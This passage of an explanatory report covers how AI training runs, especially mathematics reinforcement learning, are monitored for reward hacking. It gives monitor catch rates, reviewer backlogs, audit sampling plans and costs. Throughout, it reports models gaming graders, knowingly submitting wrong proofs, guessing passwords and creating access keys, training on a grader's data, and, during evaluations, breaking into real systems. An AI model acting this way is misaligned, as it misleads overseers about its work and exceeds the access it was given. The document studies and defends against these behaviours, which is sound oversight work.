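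The check before training screens for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. In mathematics, for example, a prompt might require an exact fraction while the verifier accepts only decimals. If the software flags an environment, a person decides whether the fault is real. Anthropic reports that this check found numerous faults, but it has not measured what share of faults the check catches, and it knows that the model trained on some faulty environments the check missed.

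During training, a second layer of software monitors the episodes themselves, which are single attempts at a task (rollouts, in mathematics). Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, wrote the summaries of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. According to Anthropic's system card, several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points in the run.

| Model and date of report | What software screened | What people read |
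|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Several hundred thousand training transcripts | Summaries and related transcripts, number not given |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Several hundred thousand training transcripts | Hundreds or thousands of transcripts |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Episodes sampled at every training step | Hundreds of transcripts |

The last two figures for human reading cover the whole alignment assessment of each model, including tests unrelated to training. For Mythos 5, Anthropic puts the total expert time at over a hundred hours. If the experts had spent a hundred hours only on reading, they would have averaged six minutes on each of a thousand transcripts.

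Someone who reads a summary sees only what the summarising model detected. In a summary of the invented rectangle solution from earlier, the model might appear to have used both the perimeter and the diagonal to find an area of 60, when the solution never used the diagonal. Summaries are better at revealing unusual actions, such as downloading a file, than missing steps in an argument.

Liu and Hu describe a general pattern of using the current best model to monitor the training of the next one. The monitor is therefore usually weaker than the model being trained, which caused problems later in 2026.

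### What the monitor caught and missed

In the test that Anthropic published in April 2026, a key part of its training monitor caught about 90 percent of the known reward hacks. This is a share of the hacks in the test, so the monitor might not flag 90 percent of all episodes that contain a hack. The figure also does not cover hacks that nobody has thought of yet.

In mathematics, the most important error that monitors miss is a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepts it. Such a rollout contains no forbidden action or odd string, so a monitor has to work out the answer itself or compare the rollout's answer with a trusted one.

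The monitor also did not reliably detect some hacks in which the model completed only the part of a task that would affect its grade. The miracle steps that Mang and colleagues described are a close equivalent in mathematics.

In another case, the monitor did not flag a hack because the prompt described it as permissible. Anthropic sometimes deliberately includes such permission in training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting. It is meant to stop a model that learns a hack in one environment from turning to worse behaviour elsewhere. Human reviewers also need to know about these prompts, or two of them may label the same rollout differently.

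Anthropic does not use the monitor's verdicts as rewards. When the monitor finds a hack, the company looks for the cause, such as a faulty reward signal, and fixes it. For subtler problems, it builds a small separate test that recreates the behaviour and uses that test to develop a fix. This keeps the monitor independent enough to show whether the fix worked.

### The mathematics in Anthropic's reports

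Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, a team spent 24 hours testing an early version. The team found, among other things, that the model knowingly submitted incorrect proofs on difficult mathematics. Anthropic says the model's competence made this behaviour harder to spot in transcripts, though still detectable.

During the training of Mythos 5, reviewers saw the model give answers that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or that it had never derived, because of its assumptions about the grader. An auditor can often catch this by comparing the final answer with the last result in the reasoning, without solving the problem. The reviewers also saw the model silently reinterpret problems it thought contained typos. In a mathematics run, that is a reason to check the problem statement, since the model may be right about the typo. Anthropic lists these behaviours but does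 not say how often they occurred or how many of the cases were mathematical.

The same review found rollouts that people could hardly read. Near the end of training, most episodes with long reasoning in a card-puzzle environment drifted from ordinary language into invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to normal prose just before it answered. If this happened on mathematics problems, a reader could still check the final answer but would often have to label the reasoning "unclear".

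Mentions of a grader may help auditors choose which rollouts to read. In Mythos 5, thoughts about a grader appeared disproportionately in environments with exploitable graders, but the model almost never wrote them down, so Anthropic had to detect them from the model's internal activity. Mythos 5.1 often did write them down. Anthropic printed a transcript drawn at random from those a classifier had flagged. It came from a mathematics environment and mentioned a "grader" twice. Anthropic thinks most flagged transcripts involve no exploit, so a mention is not evidence of one.

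### Checking every top score

One of Anthropic's rules for choosing what to read comes from its evaluations, not its training. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on AI research skills, such as making a training program run faster. Software checked every transcript for cheating and technical faults, and Anthropic excluded the trials that failed. People then validated every trial with the maximum score.

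The model found two hacks that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In the other, it found the data the grader would use to score a forecasting model and trained the forecasting model on that data.

Checking the top scores makes sense here because there are few of them and they determine the published result. But in a mathematics run with a 0-or-1 reward, every accepted rollout has the top score. At a pass rate of 40 percent, about 2.1 million of the first DeepSeek-R1 model's 5.3 million rollouts would have it.

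During training, reviewers can read rollouts that were the only success in their group, since GRPO reinforces these most strongly. Suppose a tenth of the problems are hard and the model solves each of them in 2 percent of its attempts. About 24 percent of the groups of 16 on those problems then contain exactly one success. With 32 problems per step, a run of 10,400 steps would produce nearly 7,900 lone successes on hard problems, few enough to list and sample from.

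### The overload of spring 2026

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Software could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to decide on each flag, and faults accumulated faster than people could filter or fix them. The company had discarded three days of training in February because of reward hacking, and it then discovered that some models' private reasoning had been passed to its reward code.

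Even a small shortfall in reviewing capacity adds up. If 60 flags arrive each week and reviewers can settle 50, the backlog after 12 weeks is 120 flags, more than two weeks' work. How a project handles an environment during the wait is then very important, because if the environment stays in training by default, each week of delay further trains the model on whatever is wrong with it.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and introduced a specification that every environment and reward must follow. The people responsible for each environment used the time to test and repair it. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment had to be certified again before it could be used in another training run.

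During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. The faults included reward hacks, broken tasks and configuration errors, and the environments returned to the mix only after repair. Because they were already in use, the figure gives some idea of what earlier checks had let through, although stricter standards may account for part of it. The figure covers environments, not rollouts, and Anthropic does not say how many were mathematical or exploitable.

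### When reviewers dismiss a correct flag

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. It does not say how many of these mistakes they made or why, though frequent false alarms are one likely cause.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty. The monitor flags 90 of them, along with 90 sound ones, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags.

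| Change to the process | Missed by the monitor | Wrongly dismissed | Faulty environments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Monitor catches 95 instead of 90 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Reviewers dismiss a tenth of correct flags | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Two reviewers must agree to dismiss | 10 | 3.6 | 13.6 |

The overall sensitivity is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold, here 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. In this example, halving the reviewers' mistakes helps more than halving the monitor's. The last row assumes the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes.

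Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects its reviewers to work more closely with the people who own the environments, so that the monitor raises fewer false alarms.

A developer can estimate how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags by having someone else recheck a random sample of the dismissals. If 5 of 50 dismissed flags were correct, the estimated error rate among dismissals is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 22 percent. Reviewers should also record a specific reason for each dismissal, such as "the answer equals the reference," because a vague one like "looks fine" is hard to check later.

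### Old approvals and stronger models

Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, manual reviewers found a fault in a group of environments where the model operates a computer through its screen. Some tasks opened on a login page, but the prompt gave no working password. The reward favoured models that guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys for themselves.

Anthropic then built a test with environments that had not shown the fault in training. Every production model it tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess the login details in every attempt. Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix, found that about half rewarded hacking or left an obvious way to do it, and temporarily removed those environments from future runs.

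Anthropic tested these environments before using them, and its system card gives two reasons why the tests missed the hacks. The models used for testing were older and less capable, so they couldn't find some of the hacks. And when Anthropic improved its testing process, it did not retest environments it had already approved. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these hacks when given much more computing time and suitable instructions.

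A mathematics verifier may also escape exploitation only because the model in training is too weak to find its flaw, as Huang and colleagues suspected of one of theirs. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is safe for a stronger model, and developers should attack the verifier again whenever they change the model.

### How research groups read their runs

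The published mathematics runs come mostly from small research groups, in which the people who run an experiment also read its outputs. The cases described earlier show a different pattern from Anthropic's:

| Who read | What prompted the reading | What they read | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A jump in reward | Outputs that fooled the verifier, number not given | Lone symbols and gibberish |
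| Zhao and colleagues | A collapse in response length | Responses from the failed run | Openers with no answer |
| Li and colleagues | A count of false positives | All 13,190 false positives from 20 runs | 88 percent were empty |
| DeepSeek's researchers | A surprising test score | The small model's Lean proofs | An unusual function, which they took for a new skill |
| Members of the Lean forum | Curiosity about the paper | Two printed proofs, then the released files | Proofs with the main step missing |
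| Mang and colleagues | A planned study | 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems | Six types of flawed reasoning |

A missing number in this table means only that the researchers did not publish one. They may well have read many more outputs than they mention, since papers rarely describe routine checks that found nothing.

In the first four cases, people read solutions because a number looked odd. This takes little effort, but it means that reading cannot reveal a problem before the number does. Only Mang and colleagues decided in advance how many solutions to read and how to choose them, and they were studying flawed reasoning in general rather than monitoring a training run for exploits.

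Projects that publish their outputs can gain outside readers with no stake in the result, as DeepSeek did. However, DeepSeek released finished proofs instead of training rollouts, so outsiders could review only the proofs. A project could make outside review much more useful by publishing a random sample of rewarded rollouts from each checkpoint, along with the string the verifier compared in each one.

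### A few hours of reading, or a bottleneck

Redwood Research argues that 100 random samples would probably have caught one of Anthropic's training errors. This is an optimistic view of human review, in which many faults are so common and obvious that the main problem is that nobody looks. Anthropic's later reports partly support this view. When at least 10 percent of environments are faulty, a reader who opens 29 at random and recognises every fault has a 95 percent chance of finding one. A reader who recognises only half of the faults needs to open 59 for the same chance. Manual review also exposed the password guessing early in a run, in environments that automated tests had approved.

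The opposite view is that at the scale of a large laboratory, human reviewers become the slowest part of the process and add mistakes of their own. The backlog and the dismissed flags of spring 2026 support this view, as do the events of that summer. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments after security incidents in its evaluations, and some of those environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

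Reading random transcripts is also a poor way to find the rare faults that remain once the common ones are gone. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06 percent of episodes on a large group of programming environments, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. At the 0.06 percent rate, a reader who caught every case would need to read about 5,000 random transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With 500 transcripts, the chance is 26 percent.

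The two views partly concern different tasks. Reviewers can find out that a kind of fault exists by checking a sample, and the size of that sample does not depend on the number of environments. Clearing every environment for use, the task that overwhelmed Anthropic's reviewers, means examining each one, so the work grows with the number of environments and has to be repeated when the model improves.

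A mathematics run is usually in a better position because thousands of problems share one verifier. If a reader discovers that the verifier accepts "{", a single repair protects all of them, so a few hours of reading can have a large effect. Reference answers have to be corrected individually, since each of 10,000 problems can have its own mistake. Software has to pick out the doubtful cases, and the developers face the same risk of a growing queue and hasty dismissals.

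Even with more automation, someone still needs to read transcripts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August risk report, questions whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem through its automated monitoring. It cites evaluations that should have been offline, during which models broke into real systems. The company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Anthropic admits that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It monitors training more thoroughly, so the case provides little evidence about how many exploits its training monitoring misses. But a person who had read a few of the evaluation transcripts and knew that the model should have been offline could have raised the alarm much sooner.

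## What an audit costs: a worked plan for one run

A research group that wants to read its own mathematics run has to decide how many hours to set aside and what it can expect to find in them. Take an invented run with these inputs:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 1,000 steps | chosen for the example |
| Rollouts per step | 512 problems, 16 rollouts each | chosen for the example |
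| Pass rate | 40% | assumed constant |
| Sample | 60 rollouts every 50 steps | the plan |
| Time per rollout | 5 minutes | a guess for short-answer problems |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 70% | a guess, tested with planted exploits |
| Prevalence among the rollouts drawn | 5% | the level the audit should detect |
| Growth | an exploit's odds double every 10 steps | assumed, then compared with measurements |

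The run makes about 8.2 million rollouts. Readers judge 1,200 of them, about one in 6,800, in 20 audits that take 100 hours in total. The probability that one audit finds at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.7)^60, or 88 percent, by the detection formula.

That figure depends heavily on the prevalence. It also changes for olympiad problems, because a reader may need 30 minutes for each solution. Reading 1,200 olympiad solutions would take 600 hours, and a group with only 100 hours could read 200, or 10 per audit.

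| Prevalence | One audit of 60 | All 20 audits, 1,200 readings | One audit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 1% | 34% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 57% | 0.7% |

The column for all 20 audits assumes that the prevalence stays constant. That is reasonable for a permanent fault in the verifier, but an exploit that training reinforces may appear in most rollouts long before readers have checked all 1,200.

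On olympiad problems, readers can split the same five hours per audit between quick checks and full readings. If checking a final answer takes two minutes, they can check 60 rollouts in two hours and spend the other three hours reading six solutions in full. The audit then keeps most of its power to detect lone brackets and empty answers, but has little power to detect subtle reasoning errors.

### Dividing the 60 readings

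A reasonable split is 32 random rewarded rollouts, 12 from problems whose pass rate has jumped, 12 with unfamiliar answers and 4 planted exploits.

Suppose an exploit appears in 1 percent of rewarded rollouts but in 30 percent of those with unfamiliar answers. The 12 readings from that group give a 94 percent chance of finding it, and the 32 random readings give a 20 percent chance. If all 56 real readings were random, the chance would be 33 percent. The split therefore raises the chance of finding this exploit from 33 to 95 percent, but lowers it from 33 to 20 percent for an equally common exploit that neither targeting rule picks out.

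The random rollouts still get the largest share because they can catch exploits that nobody thought to target. They total 640 over the run. If readers find no exploits in them, the upper limit on average prevalence is 3/(640 × 0.7), or about 0.7 percent.

Jumps in pass rate are more useful here than in a run with small batches, because each problem gets more rollouts between audits. If the training set has 10,000 problems, each one comes up two or three times between audits, which gives about 40 new rollouts per problem. The first audit has no earlier pass rates to compare with, so the 12 readings set aside for jumps should go to random rollouts.

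Four planted exploits are too few to measure reviewer sensitivity in one audit, but the 80 planted over the run are enough for a rough estimate. Planting four reduces the real readings in each audit from 60 to 56, which lowers the chance of finding an exploit at 5 percent prevalence from 88 to 86 percent.

None of the 60 readings covers a rejected rollout. A group can also read 60 rejected rollouts once, early in the run, which takes another five hours.

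### How often to read

The odds of an exploit are the share of rewarded rollouts that contain it divided by the share that don't. At 1 percent the odds are 1 to 99, and at 50 percent they are even. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6, doublings. If the odds double every 10 steps, that takes about 66 steps.

With audits every 50 steps, at least one always falls within those 66 steps. In the worst case, the last audit before the exploit reaches 50 percent prevalence comes almost 50 steps earlier, when prevalence is only 3 percent. The chance that readers have found the exploit by then is 71 percent. Averaged over all possible timings, the chance is 95 percent.

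The group could also split each audit in two and read 30 rollouts every 25 steps, 28 of them real. The total reading time stays at 100 hours. The table gives the average chance of finding the exploit before it fills half of the rewarded rollouts, treating all the real readings as random:

| Odds double every | 60 rollouts every 50 steps | 30 rollouts every 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 24% | 41% |
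| 5 steps | 60% | 87% |
| 10 steps | 95% | over 99% |
| 20 steps | over 99% | over 99% |

Unless each audit has a large fixed overhead, smaller and more frequent audits work better because an exploit keeps spreading between audits. Halving the batch means an exploit must be about twice as common before readers are likely to find it, which takes one more doubling. But if the odds double every 10 steps, reading 25 steps sooner saves two and a half doublings.

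### Growth in controlled experiments

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives the most direct test of the 10-step assumption, though not on mathematics. The company trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. It reports how often each word appeared before training and how many steps it took to reach half of the outputs. The last column converts those figures into doublings of the odds:

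| Rewarded word | Share of outputs at the start | Steps to 50% | Steps per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 10.9 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5.4 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5.7 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 3.0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 3.1 |

Only the rarest word spread as slowly as the plan assumes. At three steps per doubling, an exploit would go from 1 to 50 percent of outputs in about 20 steps. Audits every 50 steps would miss that rise 60 percent of the time, and audits every 25 steps would miss it 20 percent of the time. But this experiment rewarded the word on every prompt, whereas a mathematics exploit may work on only some problems. The starting shares are also rough, since they match counts out of 640 outputs and, if they are such counts, "Tuesday" had appeared only once.

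The table also suggests that growth isn't steady, since the rarer words took longer for each doubling. Moya and colleagues derive a reason for this. In their model of training, the log of the odds grows at the rate

p(1 − p)(L + qB)

Here p is the pass rate and q is the exploit's share of accepted rollouts. L measures how much an update that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours the exploit over right answers, and it can be negative. B measures how differently an update must change the model to favour the exploit instead of right answers, and it is never negative. If L and B stay fixed, the rate rises with q, so a growth rate measured while an exploit is rare may underestimate its later growth. The factor p(1 − p) lowers the rate once the verifier accepts nearly everything.

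Exploits spread much more slowly in another experiment. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen 3 models on about 750 programming problems with deliberately exploitable checkers. The rate of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and in the runs it could afford, EleutherAI got high rates only by telling the models to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheating was genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed. If an exploit's odds doubled every 50 steps, it would need about 330 steps to go from 1 to 50 percent, and even the original schedule would give readers six or seven chances to find it.

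Wang and colleagues planted six biases in model-based judges and found that the exploits took hold at very different times. Each exploit grew gradually, so they gave a range of steps for its onset as well as a single estimate.

Some exploits can't be tracked by watching for their share of rollouts to double. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the November 2026 experiment in which an exact verifier scored every rollout for 150 steps, the model had to name the features that decided whether a security rule allowed an action. One faulty verifier could not detect irrelevant features, so the model learned to list more of them. In the two main runs, the average number of features listed rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. Within about the first 50 steps, the lists were clearly longer than in runs with other verifiers, although the number of words remained ordinary. A reader at step 50 might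 see nothing odd in any one answer, so an audit for this kind of exploit needs a comparison with early rollouts.

The assumed doubling time of 10 steps is plausible but could easily be wrong by a factor of three for a new verifier. In the story experiment, use of the rewarded words doubled every 3 to 11 steps. Neither EleutherAI's experiment nor the security-rule experiment gives a doubling time or is about mathematics.

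The same exploit can also spread at different times in repeated runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 programming runs and recorded when cheating first reached half of the rollouts. The median time from five runs of a training recipe differed from the median of five other runs of the same recipe by 24 percent on average. Cheating reached that level sooner when the model wrote more rollouts per problem, and it also tended to do so when training started with easy problems. A group that raises its rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 should therefore read rollouts more often.

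Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from small runs and predicts when cheating will take over in a larger one. Its predictions missed the median by 11 percent on average. A group could use these predictions to time its audits. But the simulator learns from rollouts that a detector has labelled as cheating, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody knows about.

### Time and price of expert grading

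An expert takes about half an hour to grade a full proof. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading about 1,360 university-level proofs, or at least 44 minutes per proof. The project had two experts grade each proof whenever possible. If every proof was graded twice, each reading took at least 22 minutes.

Grading went faster for *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, about a tenth of them twice. Even if all 13 had worked 40-hour weeks, they would have averaged only 22 minutes per grading. They marked each proof simply as correct or incorrect, had official solutions for many problems, and later also saw a model's list of possible gaps, which they said helped them work faster. An auditor who prepares reference solutions in advance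 may therefore need less than 30 minutes for an olympiad rollout. The five-minute figure for a short-answer rollout is harder to check against published work, so a group should replace it with its own timing after the first batch.

Expert graders also make mistakes. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate that if the judges' errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, the plan's 1,120 real readings would include about 56 wrong verdicts.

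Having a second reader check every flag adds a few hours and removes false alarms, but it doesn't recover exploits the first reader missed. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded all 48 solutions independently and then settled their disagreements together. Using this procedure in the olympiad version of the plan would raise the reading time from 600 to 1,200 hours.

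Job advertisements from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, give an idea of the price. *PhD Mathematician AI Assessment Specialist* offers $73 an hour for checking models' answers and proofs, and *Mathematics Research Collaborator (Part-time)* offers research mathematicians $80 to $110 an hour. At these rates, the mathematicians' wages would be $7,300 to $11,000 for the 100-hour plan and $43,800 to $66,000 for the 600-hour version. A laboratory would also pay the recruiter's fee.

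The group also has to build the sampling and logging tools. Redwood Research estimates that noticing Anthropic's 8 percent fault should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training would take a couple of person-weeks. Two person-weeks is about 80 hours, almost as long as the reading takes, but later runs can reuse the tools.

### Letting a model read everything

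A model can read every rollout and pass suspicious ones to people. If it raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the run's 8.2 million rollouts, people receive about 82,000 false flags. Limiting it to rewarded rollouts helps, but not enough. Suppose that 0.1 percent of them contain an exploit and the model catches 90 percent of those:

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Rewarded rollouts | 3,276,800 |
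| Rewarded rollouts with an exploit | 3,277 |
| Exploits flagged | 2,949 |
| Sound rollouts flagged | 32,735 |
| Hours to read every flag at 5 minutes each | about 2,970 |

Reading every flag would take 30 times as long as the whole plan, and only one flag in 12 would identify a real problem. Anthropic's reviewers fell behind on a similar set of flags in spring 2026.

People can find out whether an exploit exists by reading only a sample of the flags. In this example, 8.3 percent of flags are real exploits, 83 times the share among all rewarded rollouts. If the plan's 24 targeted readings went to randomly chosen flags, one audit would have a 76 percent chance of finding the exploit, compared with 2 percent for 24 random rewarded rollouts. A monitor with many false alarms is therefore very useful for choosing what to read, even though it produces far too many flags for people to read them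 all.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate is optimistic for proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared the verdicts of three cheap models with human verdicts on 1,000 olympiad solutions. By majority vote, the models passed 91.2 percent of the solutions that people had passed, so they wrongly failed almost 9 percent of them. At that rate, a run with 3.3 million rewarded proofs would produce about 288,000 false flags.

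Grayzel also tested a stricter rule that passed a solution only if all three models passed it. People had still failed about 15 percent of the solutions that passed under this rule. In an audit, solutions like these would never reach a person, because all three models had passed them.

For this reason, the plan keeps its 32 random readings, nearly all of which will be of unflagged rollouts. Suppose the monitor never flags a certain kind of fluent wrong answer that makes up 5 percent of rewarded rollouts. Readers who open only flagged rollouts will never see it. The random readings have a 68 percent chance of finding it in one audit and 90 percent in two. But they can't confirm that the monitor misses very little. Even after 640 clean readings, up to 0.7 percent of the unflagged rollouts, or about 22,000, could still contain exploits.

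The monitor's own cost varies just as widely. Dekoninck and colleagues report that having models grade 292 proofs in 2025 cost about 40 cents per proof for GPT-5, which had the highest accuracy, and just over 1 cent for Qwen3-235B. At those prices, grading all of the run's rewarded rollouts would cost about $1.3 million with GPT-5 or $43,000 with Qwen3-235B. A group could have the cheap model read every rewarded rollout and the expensive one recheck those it flags, but any exploit the cheap model missed would never reach the second stage.

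Audit results could also be used to correct the training updates directly. Moya and colleagues tried this with a small model on a digit-replacement task whose verifier checked only the last two digits. Ordinary training ended with 99.4 percent of outputs accepted and 2.2 percent correct. When the researchers used true labels for a random quarter of the accepted outputs to correct each update, 95.2 percent were correct. A program could supply those labels, but in the plan's run people would have to label about 820,000 rollouts, which would take about 68,000 hours at five minutes each. It is much better to have people look for a fault that someone can then repair.

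### The cost of stopping or rerunning

A small training run can cost less than paying people to audit it. Prime Intellect spent $0.64 and half an hour on a 100-step run, so it could have repeated the run more than 100 times for the price of one hour of a mathematician's time. The 4-billion-parameter runs by Deng and colleagues took an average of 49 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or about $100 at $2 per GPU-hour. For experiments of this size, it makes sense to read a few dozen rollouts and rerun the experiment if something is wrong.

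Those runs produced roughly 1,000 short rollouts per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the plan's 8.2 million rollouts would take about 8,100 GPU-hours and cost $16,000. If an exploit takes over at step 300, a group that audits has to repeat about 50 steps, while a group that doesn't discovers the exploit at the end and has to repeat 700. The audit saves 650 steps, worth about $10,600, but costs at least $7,300, so it pays for itself only if the chance of such an exploit is above about 70 percent.

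If a larger model and longer solutions made the run 100 times as expensive, the audit would save more than $1 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.7 percent. Both calculations overstate the benefit if a reward curve or an oracle grader would have exposed the exploit anyway. They also leave out the harm from an undetected exploit that stays in the finished model.

On 64 GPUs, the run would take about 127 hours. Pausing training for five hours at each of 20 audits would leave the GPUs idle for 100 hours and raise the bill by almost 80 percent. It is cheaper to keep training, save checkpoints often and return to one if the readers find a problem.

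The readers then have to work quickly, because this run completes a step every 7.6 minutes. At that rate, an exploit whose odds double every 10 steps goes from 1 to 50 percent in about eight and a half hours. If one person draws a sample in the evening and reads it the next day, the exploit may have become dominant before the report arrives. Five people who each read 12 rollouts immediately would finish in an hour, or about eight steps, for the same total wages.
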